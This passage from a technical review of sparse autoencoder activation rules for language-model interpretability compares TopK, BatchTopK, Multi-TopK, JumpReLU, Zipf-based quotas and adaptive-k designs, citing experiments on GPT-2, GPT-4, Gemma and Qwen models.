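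The top-k rule itself did little to keep the number of dead units low. The ReLU autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison had about as few dead units as their TopK autoencoders, or fewer. Gao and colleagues kept the ReLU units alive by other means, such as reinitializing dead ones four times during training. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a significant reduction in dead units to the top-k activation itself, but the 2024 experiments do not support this.

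### No penalty and no shrinkage

Gao and colleagues list four benefits of the top-k rule. The first is that it removes the need for an L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage.

They tested this by checking whether different activations would give a better reconstruction. For each input, they ran the encoder, then fixed the set of active units and the dictionary. They adjusted the active units' values, keeping them positive, to minimize the squared error. This is essentially the least-squares step of iterative thresholding. In the earlier shrinkage example, it would raise the activation from 4.5 to the true value of 5.

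The adjustment raised the activations of ReLU autoencoders on average, as one would expect if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller, and increases and decreases balanced out, which is good evidence that the top-k rule avoids shrinkage. The adjustment still noticeably improved the reconstructions of both kinds of autoencoder, as well as the language model's predictions when it used those reconstructions, so TopK activations also contain errors.

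The experiment also shows that shrinkage was only part of the problem with ReLU autoencoders, because they still reconstructed worse than TopK autoencoders after the adjustment. Since the adjustment gives each autoencoder the best possible values for its active units, the remaining difference must come from which units were active or from the atoms.

### Choosing the number of active units directly

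The second benefit is that k sets L0 directly. When Gao and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, they tried five penalty weights with four learning rates each. They could not get an exact L0 from any of these, so they had to interpolate between the results to compare methods at L0 = 128. One version of ProLU, an activation function with a learned threshold for each unit, never exceeded an L0 of 25, even with a small penalty.

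Direct control also made it possible to study the effect of sparsity systematically. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with different values of k and different numbers of units, n, on GPT-4 activations. They fitted the error with the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activations. With 65,536 units and k = 32, the formula gives about 0.45. Doubling the number of units lowers this to 0.42, and then quadrupling k lowers it to 0.34.

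The second term does not depend on n, so it gives the error that would remain however many units the autoencoder had, about 0.20 for k = 32. Gao and colleagues had not expected any error to remain, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder could in principle reconstruct everything. They suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise, which extra units reduce only very slowly. In a test on random 768-dimensional data, the error did fall much more slowly as the autoencoder grew than it had on GPT-2's activations.

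The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions. It also does not give a best k, because a larger k always reduces the error. Choosing k still requires a judgement about interpretability, but it no longer requires searching for the λ that produces the desired k.

### Comparison with other activation functions

TopK's third benefit is lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders. Gated autoencoders use one calculation to decide whether a unit is active and another to estimate its value, which lets them avoid shrinkage while still training with an L1 penalty.

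With 32,768 units on GPT-2 Small, TopK had a lower error than ReLU and ProLU and about the same error as Gated. With L0 fixed at 128, its advantage over ReLU increased with the number of units, which matters for very large dictionaries.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TopK performed best overall. It outperformed Gated at preserving the language model's predictions. They replaced GPT-2's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. With 131,072 units, TopK worsened predictions less than any other method at the same sparsity. It also worsened them less at the same reconstruction error, so its remaining errors apparently mattered less for prediction. Results on GPT-4 were similar, although Gao and colleagues were less confident in those runs.

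Training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and cutting off its smaller activations afterwards sometimes worked better than training it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity. Some of the benefit of a hard cut-off is therefore available without using one in training.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the autoencoders had learned features that people would expect a language model to have. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single unit that best predicted the answer to each. TopK units generally predicted the answers better than ReLU units, and both did far better than individual entries of the residual stream. The test takes little compute but, as they acknowledge, relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

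### Fewer stray activations

The fourth benefit is that a unit's activations are more likely to share a theme. People often judge a unit by its strongest activations, but many units in ReLU autoencoders also respond weakly to unrelated text. The top-k rule sets most of these responses to zero, because they rarely rank among the k largest.

To measure this, Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that describes a unit by the token patterns that activate it. For each of up to 16 passages that activate the unit, N2G finds the shortest piece of text that still produces at least half the original activation. It then tests which tokens in that piece can be replaced without switching the unit off. The resulting patterns predict where the unit will be active in other text.

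Recall is the share of the unit's activations that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of the predictions that are correct. Both are necessary because, for example, if a unit responds only to the ends of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" has perfect recall but poor precision. For one GPT-2 unit that responded to words such as "pranks" and "Prankster", N2G reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, which responded to digits in dates and codes, they were only 0.06 and 0.05.

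On GPT-2 Small, N2G's explanations of TopK units had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU units, and a little over 0.9 times the precision. The autoencoders had the same number of units and a similar L0, so the higher recall was not simply due to TopK having fewer activations. N2G could describe a larger share of the activations that TopK kept.

However, N2G recognizes only simple patterns of tokens. A unit for an abstract idea that people can express in many ways would get a low score even if every activation made sense. Gao and colleagues found such units in GPT-4, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. TopK reduced stray activations but did not eliminate them, and Gao and colleagues report that many randomly chosen activations of the GPT-4 units still did not fit a single meaning.

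In a stricter test of the N2G explanations, Gao and colleagues replaced every unit's real activation with the value its explanation predicted, reconstructed GPT-2's activations from those values, and ran the rest of the model on the result. In the best case, the model predicted the next token better than a bigram model, which uses only the current token. But the explanations still missed most of what the real activations had contributed.

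### What GPT-4 loses when it uses the reconstruction

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-unit autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even a very large autoencoder therefore left out information that GPT-4 had needed a great deal of compute to learn. The loss of information was much smaller than nine tenths of GPT-4's knowledge, though, because a language model's loss falls only slowly as its training compute increases.

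Gao and colleagues introduced the comparison with training compute because the usual measure at the time was too lenient. That measure set the loss with the original activations at 100% and the loss with all activations replaced by zeros at 0%. Zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on this scale.

OpenAI lacked the compute to train this autoencoder until its error stopped falling, so the 10% figure is not the limit of the method. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of units, so doubling the units required about 1.6 times as many tokens.

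### Changing k after training

Training one autoencoder and choosing k later would be convenient, but it requires a progressive code, in which the units with the largest activations give a rough reconstruction and each further unit improves it. A TopK autoencoder learns such a code only up to the k used in training. Beyond that, it shows the overfitting to k described earlier, where a few extra units improve the reconstruction slightly but many make it substantially worse.

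A likely reason is that training reconstructs each input without the activations ranked below the k-th. These activations can be large and positive, and their atoms can overlap with the top k atoms, because the loss doesn't penalize this overlap as long as the units stay out of the top k. Adding them later makes the reconstruction overshoot, as the second atom did in the earlier example with the input (3, 4).

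Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, trains the same network with more than one value of k. In their example, the reconstruction loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, the network reconstructs each input twice, from its 32 largest activations and from its 128 largest, and the second error counts for one eighth as much. Training therefore also pushes the units ranked 33 to 128 to improve the reconstruction. This was enough to produce a progressive code at every number of units tested, including numbers above 128. The error at k itself was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK training.

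Multi-TopK also makes it possible, after training, to replace the top-k rule with JumpReLU and a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active units vary from token to token. With ordinary TopK training, the threshold did as well as the top-k rule only if it kept no more units on average than the k used in training. With Multi-TopK training, the threshold and the top-k rule gave almost the same error at every sparsity.

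*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on vision models, takes another approach to the activations that the top-k rule discards. It proposes two additional penalties that make the activations sparser before the selection. TopK had made this kind of penalty unnecessary, but here the penalties supplement the top-k rule, and k still limits how many units can be active.

### When k approaches the number of dimensions

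A fixed k does not guarantee a useful sparse code if k is large. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so an autoencoder with k = 512 can use two thirds as many atoms for every token as there are dimensions. It can then reduce the reconstruction error by learning the directions in which the activations vary most and using them for nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does. Each token still has exactly 512 active units, but many units lose their lifetime sparsity.

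Gao and colleagues looked for dense solutions by measuring how often the 768 most active units in each autoencoder were active. These solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512. Adding more units then reduced the error much less than at smaller k, and the units were noticeably harder to interpret. Scores on the 61 classification tasks also got worse.

Gao and colleagues also measured how widely each unit affected the model's output. They removed one active unit at a time and recorded the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, at the current position and those after it. The effective share of scores that changed was 10 to 14% for the autoencoders' units and about 60% for individual entries of the residual stream. Raising k at first made the effects more concentrated, but the trend reversed at k = 512.

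N2G gave a misleading result in this range. With 2,048 units and k = 512, a quarter of the units are active on each token, and they were easy to explain with N2G. A program that predicts that such a unit is always active will often be right without capturing what the unit represents.

Some units were dense even in autoencoders with a suitable k. The two most active units were always the same in various autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. One responded more strongly later in the text and was active on about 40% of tokens, while the other responded more strongly near the beginning and was active on about 35%. A unit for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, was active on about 20%. The ten densest units often included pairs whose atoms pointed in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspect that this was a failure of training, with one unit in the pair cancelling stray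 activations of the other.

Makhzani and Frey's lifetime rule would have prevented the densest of these units, because it strictly limits how often each unit can be active. A unit that tracks position in a text probably should be active often, so this limit would have distorted it.

### The same budget for every token

Gao and colleagues' own main objection to TopK is that it uses exactly k units for every token, which they call "likely suboptimal." They write that it would be better to limit the average number of units.

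Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, and they suggest that these tokens carry more features because the model has had more text to work with. The first token was much easier to reconstruct than the rest. With k = 32, every token gets 32 units, so the first token may get more than it needs while later ones get too few. The passages were all only 64 tokens long, which may have hidden some of the problem. Gao and colleagues thought this might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

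### Which rule the leading laboratories use

Google DeepMind did not adopt TopK for its main public autoencoders. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They use JumpReLU with a learned threshold for each unit, because earlier comparisons had found it slightly better than other methods. To control the number of active units, they add the penalty

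λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)²

where L* is the target. If L* is 50, the penalty is zero when exactly 50 units are active and rises as the number moves away from 50 in either direction. This gives them much of the direct control that Gao and colleagues wanted from TopK, without forcing every token to use the same number. They also penalize units that are active too often, which addresses the dense units directly.

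Apart from the activation function, much of the training is still the same as OpenAI's. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, keep the atoms at length one, and use a variant of Gao's code for sparse computation. These parts of the 2024 design do not depend on the top-k rule.

Alibaba's Qwen team chose TopK for its open release of autoencoders. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes autoencoders for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and presents them as tools for developing models as well as interpreting them. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Qwen provides one autoencoder for each of the 48 layers, each with 131,072 units and k = 100, so about one unit in 1,300 is active on each token.

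OpenAI and Anthropic also continue to work with sparse autoencoders. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) cites the 2024 paper and describes how OpenAI had previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning by finding the units whose activations changed most. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces a "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoder. Neither publication is evidence that TopK is standard at these companies, because sparse autoencoders can use several activation functions.

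Smaller projects often copy the 2024 settings closely. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of autoencoders trained on programming text, uses k = 50, unit-length atoms and a 512-unit auxiliary loss weighted by 1/32. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that adds the auxiliary loss only periodically. Cheng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 units on a reasoning model and lowered k from 200 to 20 over the first half of the first epoch. This combines OpenAI's version of the rule with a schedule like Makhzani and Frey's from 2013.

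Barez and colleagues recommend TopK when computing power is limited or researchers need results quickly, because it does not require a search for a penalty weight. They report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. For researchers who can tune extensively, they cite JumpReLU as giving the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, but they warn that such gains do not reliably lead to better results in applications.

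## BatchTopK and other ways of sharing the budget across inputs

Gao and colleagues thought it would be better to limit the average number of active units per token than to give every token exactly k. Bussmann and colleagues did this with BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. They posted the idea online in July 2024 and published the paper that December.

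### One competition for the whole batch

At each training step, the encoder computes every unit's activation on each of the n tokens in the batch. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest of these activations, whichever tokens and units they belong to, and sets the rest to zero. With 4,096 tokens, 24,576 units and k = 32, it keeps 131,072 of about 100 million activations. The decoder reconstructs each token from that token's remaining activations. The loss is the squared error plus OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead units.

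Sharing the budget across inputs can reduce the total error. If the atoms are orthogonal and have length one, keeping an activation z lowers the squared error on its input by z², so the best use of a fixed budget is to keep the largest activations in the batch. Suppose the atoms behind the earlier table of 16 activations were orthogonal, and all 16 activations together gave perfect reconstructions. Keeping the top two per input would leave a total squared error of 280, while keeping the top eight overall would leave 140. However, 111 of those 140 would come from input D, which would get no units. Real atoms overlap, so the argument holds only approximately.

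The rule also favours long input vectors. If the offsets are zero, doubling an input doubles all its activations, so more of them are selected. This helps reduce squared error, because the same relative error adds more to the total on a longer vector. But a longer vector doesn't necessarily contain more concepts.

### A threshold after training

As under the lifetime rule, a token's code in training depends on the rest of its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a threshold after training. They find the smallest positive activation that survives in each of a number of batches, and take the average:

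θ = average over batches of min{z : z > 0}

The autoencoder then keeps every activation above θ and sets the rest to zero, which is JumpReLU with one threshold for all units. For example, if the smallest activations kept in two batches are 8 and 5, θ is 6.5. Input D in the earlier table, whose largest activation is 7, kept no activations when it was batched with A, B and C. With the threshold, it keeps one regardless of the other inputs.

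A threshold doesn't fix the number of active units, so the average can drift away from k. Stępień and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders for comparison with their own SoftSAE. The average at test time was 152.8 with k = 140 on image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, and 150.6 with k = 160 on Gemma 2 2B. They trained the image autoencoders on one collection of images and tested them on another, which may explain why that average exceeded k. Because of this drift, two autoencoders with the same nominal k aren't always equally sparse.

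Makhzani and Frey turned off the winner-take-all competition after training, which suited classification. People who want to interpret a language model's features one by one need the code to stay sparse, and the threshold keeps it sparse.

### What the flexibility gains

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens of web text in batches of 4,096. They set k to 16, 32 or 64. For GPT-2 they tried four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 24,576 units, and for Gemma they used 16,384 units.

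BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models. With few exceptions, it also did less damage to the language model's predictions when its reconstructions replaced the original activations. Compared with JumpReLU, BatchTopK did better on both measures on GPT-2. On Gemma it reconstructed better at every k, but preserved the predictions better only at k = 16. Unlike BatchTopK, JumpReLU relies on a penalty weight to set its sparsity, so Bussmann and colleagues had to search for weights that gave roughly 16, 32 and 64 active units.

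BatchTopK's gain over TopK appears modest. In the Gemma experiments by Stępień and colleagues, the two methods explained the same share of the variance to three decimal places at k = 40, 80 and 160, but BatchTopK used 4 to 6% fewer active units.

With BatchTopK, some tokens activated a single unit and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active units were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. TopK would activate k units even for this marker. The spread supports the view that a fixed k is too rigid, though BatchTopK could also produce a spread for less useful reasons, such as differences in vector length.

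Bussmann and colleagues expected the units to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the architectures are so similar, but they did not test whether people could interpret them. Their expectation is plausible, but a token with 80 active units takes more work to read than one with 32, and the paper doesn't examine how useful the extra units are.

### Fixing the total or fixing each unit's share

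BatchTopK and the 2015 lifetime rule both use the batch to decide which activations to keep. The lifetime rule keeps the same number for every unit, which also fixes the total. BatchTopK fixes only the total, so it can keep thousands of a unit's activations or none. It therefore still needs the auxiliary loss for dead units, whereas the lifetime rule gives every unit a training signal, provided its activations are positive.

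Ayonrinde's work includes a method similar to each rule. Mutual Choice autoencoders select the largest activations in the whole batch, as BatchTopK does. Ayonrinde developed them at about the same time as BatchTopK and describes the two as closely analogous. Feature Choice autoencoders instead give each unit a quota of tokens. If all the quotas are equal, this is the lifetime rule applied to language.

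Giving every unit the same quota of activations fits language badly because some features are much more common than others, as was also true of pen strokes. With 4,096 tokens per batch, k = 32 and 24,576 units, each unit would be active about five times per batch, or on 0.13% of tokens. But a unit for commas might be useful on 200 of those tokens, while a unit for a rare disease might not be needed in a hundred batches.

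To find a better distribution, Ayonrinde counted how often each unit was active in autoencoders that OpenAI had released. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in English. If i is a unit's rank by frequency, its quota is proportional to

1 / (i + β)^α

with α about 1 and β about 6.8 for GPT-2. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation overall, and for 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. The least active units fell well below it. Applied to the batch above, the formula gives very unequal quotas:

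| Unit's rank by frequency | Equal quota | Zipf quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 2,069 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 24,576 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

Under Zipf's law, only about the 3,000 most frequent units would get more places than under equal quotas, and the other 21,500 would get fewer. The rarest would be active less than once per batch. Ayonrinde notes that batches must therefore be large enough for every unit to be active every few batches.

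These frequencies describe the units that TopK autoencoders learned, and the features that the language model uses could be distributed differently. But when Ayonrinde compared the two kinds of quota directly, Zipf quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal ones, which is strong evidence that equal quotas are wrong for text.

### Results with unequal quotas

Ayonrinde trained the autoencoders on GPT-2 Small in batches of 1,536 tokens, for 10,000 steps or until they converged. Training began with Mutual Choice. An optional second stage fine-tuned the network with Feature Choice, using the Zipf quotas and no auxiliary losses. Both versions preserved GPT-2's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity.

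The first stage used an extra loss for "dying" units, which Ayonrinde defines as units that are among the least active 25% and are active less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for their rank. The loss works like OpenAI's for dead units but applies earlier, because a unit that OpenAI's loss has just revived may still be active too rarely to learn much.

Ayonrinde reports that Feature Choice left no dead units, even at 16 million and 34 million units, the sizes at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's autoencoders, respectively, had some. The comparison is uneven, since OpenAI and Anthropic were working with far larger language models, and the set-up Ayonrinde describes goes up to only 24,576 units. A quota also makes a low count of dead units almost automatic, so a better test would be whether the units it keeps alive represent anything worth finding.

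Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, also vary the target rate across units. They divide the units into equal-sized groups and give each group half the target rate of the one before. If the first group's target is 10% of tokens, the tenth group's is about 0.02%. These targets cover a wide range of frequencies without requiring a curve fitted to an earlier autoencoder.

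The algorithm controls how often each unit is active by adjusting an offset, rather than by having the units in a group compete. The offsets are much like the thresholds that Rumelhart and Zipser adjusted in 1985. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm compares each unit's recent activity with its target. It lowers the offset if the unit was active too often, but raises it only if the unit was active on fewer than one token in a million. The target is therefore a ceiling, and units can settle at different rates below it. The offsets also have a lower limit, so a few units that represent very common features can exceed their targets.

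Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their method recovers the true features when the data come from a suitable statistical model. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the practical version traded off sparsity and reconstruction about as well as TopK, and it learned more consistent features across runs with different random starting weights. Because each unit's offset stays fixed after training, a token's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

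### Choosing k for each input

BatchTopK gives a token more units when it has more large activations. Stępień and colleagues call this variation "largely incidental", because several large activations may be redundant. In the earlier example with the input (3, 4), all three activations were large, although the third atom alone was enough.

Their SoftSAE has a separate small network that looks at the input x and predicts how many units it needs:

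k̂ = k_max × σ(MLP(x))

Here MLP is a network with one hidden layer, and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. k_max is twice the target average, so with a target of 80, a token can have up to 160 active units. A penalty helps keep the average of k̂ from rising above the target.

An ordinary top-k step would give this small network no useful gradient, because changing k̂ from 40.2 to 40.3 doesn't change which units are selected. For most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k̂. As the selection becomes sharper, the autoencoder can get around the limit by storing information in units with tiny but nonzero weights. To prevent this, the last phase of training freezes the small network and uses an ordinary top-k step, as the finished autoencoder does.

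The predictor assigned few units to images of a single bird against a plain background and many to images with text or several objects, which agrees with ordinary ideas of complexity. But covering part of an image with a black rectangle reduced k̂ less than blurring or filling in the same content, apparently because the predictor wrongly treated the rectangle's sharp edges as information.

SoftSAE's better-judged budgets did not improve reconstruction. On Gemma, with about 302 active units per token, SoftSAE explained 92.0% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 92.8%. Keeping the largest activations is evidently hard to beat for reducing squared error. SoftSAE did show less absorption, in which a general unit stays off in some cases because a more specific unit covers them. But it took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the other methods.

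*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) gets its measure of complexity from outside the autoencoder. GPT-4.1-mini rated passages from 0 to 10 for qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. A linear model, trained on these ratings, predicts them from the language model's activations on the last token of a passage. For the smallest language model tested, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.72. An S-shaped function converts the predicted rating into a k between 20 and 320, so a passage halfway up the scale gets 170 units.

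Yao and colleagues report that their design had lower reconstruction error than seven others at the same sparsity, including TopK and BatchTopK. But they trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 passages, or about 15 examples per unit. BatchTopK's original experiments used 4,000 times as many tokens. With so little data, the results may reflect how quickly each design learns more than how well it works once fully trained. A passage's difficulty for a reader is also only an indirect measure of how many features the model represents at a single token.

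Two other designs do not set a target for k. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* describes a 2025 algorithm that adds units, largest activation first, until their combined length is as close as possible to the length of the input. The algorithm calculates combined length as the square root of the sum of the squared activations, assuming atoms of length one. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, it takes the activation of 5 and stops, so it avoids the redundant second atom. The calculation is exact only if the selected atoms are orthogonal. Otherwise the combined length can match the input's length while the reconstruction is wrong.

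*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a function called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero. τ is chosen so that the results add up to one. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 give τ = 0.55 and outputs of 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. If the first score is 2.5 instead, τ is 1.5 and only the first unit stays active. If the scores are nearly equal, such as 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, all four units stay active. An input with one dominant feature therefore activates fewer units than an input with several comparable features.

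The number of active units also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 by four leaves one active unit instead of two. The network learns this scale by reducing reconstruction error, with no penalty or target for sparsity, so users can't directly choose how sparse the code will be. Because the outputs always add up to one, they give each unit's share of the reconstruction, not how strongly its feature is present.

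On GPT-2 Small with 3,072 units, sparsemax had an error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for both TopK and BatchTopK at k = 32. Wang and colleagues do not report sparsemax's average number of active units with these results, so its lower error may come from a denser code. Doubling the dictionary to 6,144 units raised TopK's error to 0.059 and sparsemax's to 0.038, and doubling it again lowered both. A larger dictionary should not increase the error several times over, so something other than the activation function probably affected these runs.

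Their image experiments tested whether sparsemax can help choose k for other designs. Sparsemax used an average of 24 units per sample on ImageNet, so they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24 instead of 32. On a set of food photographs, the smaller k improved BatchTopK's classification accuracy in all five tests, by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. TopK's accuracy rose in three tests and fell in two, including a drop from 55% to 48% when all its units were available.

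### What each rule assumes about text

A sparsity rule can be read as assumptions about the data. *AbsTopK* shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm with a particular penalty. For TopK, the penalty is zero for codes with up to k active units and infinite for all others. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) interprets the rules as priors, meaning beliefs about the code before seeing the input. Training then amounts to looking for the most probable codes given the prior and the data.

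| Rule | Implied belief about a token's active units |
|---|---|
| TopK | There are exactly k, and every set of k units is equally likely |
| BatchTopK | The number varies from token to token, with an average of k |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | The number varies, with no fixed average |

All three rules also assume that tokens are independent and that the distribution of active units is the same at every position in a text. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of two language models violate both assumptions. The number of dimensions in which the activations vary grew steadily with position, which suggests that later tokens carry more concepts. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activations.

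The growing number of dimensions is a more serious problem for TopK than for BatchTopK. TopK cannot give later tokens more units, even if they need them. BatchTopK has no built-in allowance for later tokens, but it gives them more units if their activations are larger. Neither rule uses the earlier tokens.

Lubana and colleagues also prove that too small a budget breaks up the structure of the data. A fixed set of k atoms can reconstruct points in at most k dimensions. If the inputs within a small neighbourhood vary in more than k dimensions, an accurate autoencoder must use different sets of units for nearby inputs. For example, if k = 1 and the inputs fill a disc, each atom can reconstruct only the points along one line. Covering the disc takes many atoms, and two neighbouring points may have no active units in common. Someone reading the codes would then see one continuous quantity in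 the model as many separate features.

Their alternative splits each token's activations into two parts. An attention mechanism predicts one part from the earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes the remainder, which is the only part that has to be independent across tokens.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that individual units also have a memory of sorts. After a unit in an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder becomes active, the language model's activations stay aligned with its atom for some time. The alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. They therefore keep BatchTopK's competition, with k = 20, but let each unit carry its activation forward:

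h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

Here a_t is the unit's new activation on token t, h_t is the value that the decoder uses, and λ is a learned parameter of the unit, between 0 and 0.999. If λ is 0, the unit behaves as usual. If λ is 0.9, an activation of 10 contributes 1 to the current reconstruction, 0.9 to the next and 0.81 to the one after, and its contribution halves every six to seven tokens. A unit that is selected once can therefore help to reconstruct many tokens.

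Most units learned short memories, but a few retained information such as the current subject over long stretches of text. The budget of 20 applies only to new activations, so the decoder can use many more units on each token. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 units per token, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard designs. The method adds one number per unit, whereas the attention mechanism of Lubana and colleagues adds about a billion parameters at the same dictionary size. The attention mechanism also reconstructed less accurately with an equivalent budget.

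## The advantages claimed then and now

Researchers have given six main reasons for keeping only the largest activations, but they have not given all six at every stage.

| Claimed advantage | k-sparse, 2013 | Winner-take-all, 2015 | TopK, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity set directly | Yes, for each image | Yes, for each unit | Yes, for each token |
| No penalty to tune | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast encoding | Yes | Only fast training | No |
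| Protection against dead units | No, it needs a schedule for k | Yes | Yes, through added remedies |
| Unbiased activations | No | No | Yes |
| Better features | Yes, for classification | Yes, for classification | Yes, for interpretation |

Even where the entries agree, the claims can differ in substance, because both the rival methods and the purpose of the features changed.

### Speed and bias depend on the rival

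In 2013, the alternative to the k-sparse encoder was a slow iterative search. In 2024, it was a ReLU autoencoder, whose encoder performs the same matrix multiplication but doesn't rank the results. The top-k step therefore added a small amount of computation. BatchTopK adds more, since it ranks a whole batch of activations at once. *Prof-K* (2026) describes a faster selection routine and tests it in BatchTopK training. On a laptop graphics processor, the routine selects the largest values from 268 million numbers in 3.9 milliseconds, compared with 22.1 for PyTorch's standard function. Both select the same activations, so the choice between them doesn't affect what the autoencoder learns.

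The claim of unbiased activations is new because the competing methods of 2013 mostly did not have the bias that an L1 penalty causes by shrinking activations. Makhzani and Frey compared their network with restricted Boltzmann machines, dropout autoencoders and denoising autoencoders, none of which relied on an L1 penalty. They mentioned L1 minimization only as a slow way to find sparse codes, and the penalty they criticized acted on each unit's average activation. Shrinkage misleads someone who reads an activation as the strength of a concept, but it would have mattered less to Makhzani and Frey, who used the features for classification. A classifier learns a weight for each feature, so it can partly compensate for activations that are all too small.

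The claim has weakened somewhat since 2024. Barez and colleagues note that researchers now use the L1 autoencoder mainly as a baseline, and that comparisons with it partly reflect shrinkage, not just dictionary quality. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders also avoid shrinkage. A code without systematic bias can still have inaccurate activations, because the amortisation gap affects every one-step encoder.

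### Choosing k instead of a penalty weight

Researchers who set k directly still have to choose its value. Most papers treat the choice as a matter of preference in trading off sparsity against reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that k has a correct value and that an autoencoder with a different k learns the wrong features.

A case with two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), shows how this can happen. Suppose half the inputs contain B alone and half contain both. If k = 1 and the atoms are A and B, the autoencoder reconstructs (0, 1) perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on (1, 1). If the first atom is (0.71, 0.71) instead, which merges A with B, it reconstructs both inputs almost perfectly. With k = 2, the original atoms would have reconstructed both inputs, so merging A with B would not have reduced the error.

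Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the idea on synthetic data with known features. Their smallest data set had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of the inputs, so two were active on average, and feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another autoencoder at this correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its budget is an average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0.

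When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature 0 less likely to occur with the others, the atoms acquired a negative component of feature 0. This could be a serious problem in language, where most concepts have little to do with one another. Their example is a unit for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

A larger data set had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 again learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them correctly, but in one with an L0 of 5, the errors affected every unit. Yet the autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than one built from the true features with the same L0 (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training does not settle on it, wherever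 it starts.

The usual evidence for new designs, including TopK and BatchTopK, is a lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. This evidence is unreliable when L0 is too low, because a dictionary of mixtures of features then has a lower error than the correct dictionary.

The experiments also suggest that controlling sparsity indirectly, through a penalty, can be an advantage when nobody knows the right L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the same data, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. A TopK or BatchTopK autoencoder keeps to the number its designer chooses, even if that number is wrong.

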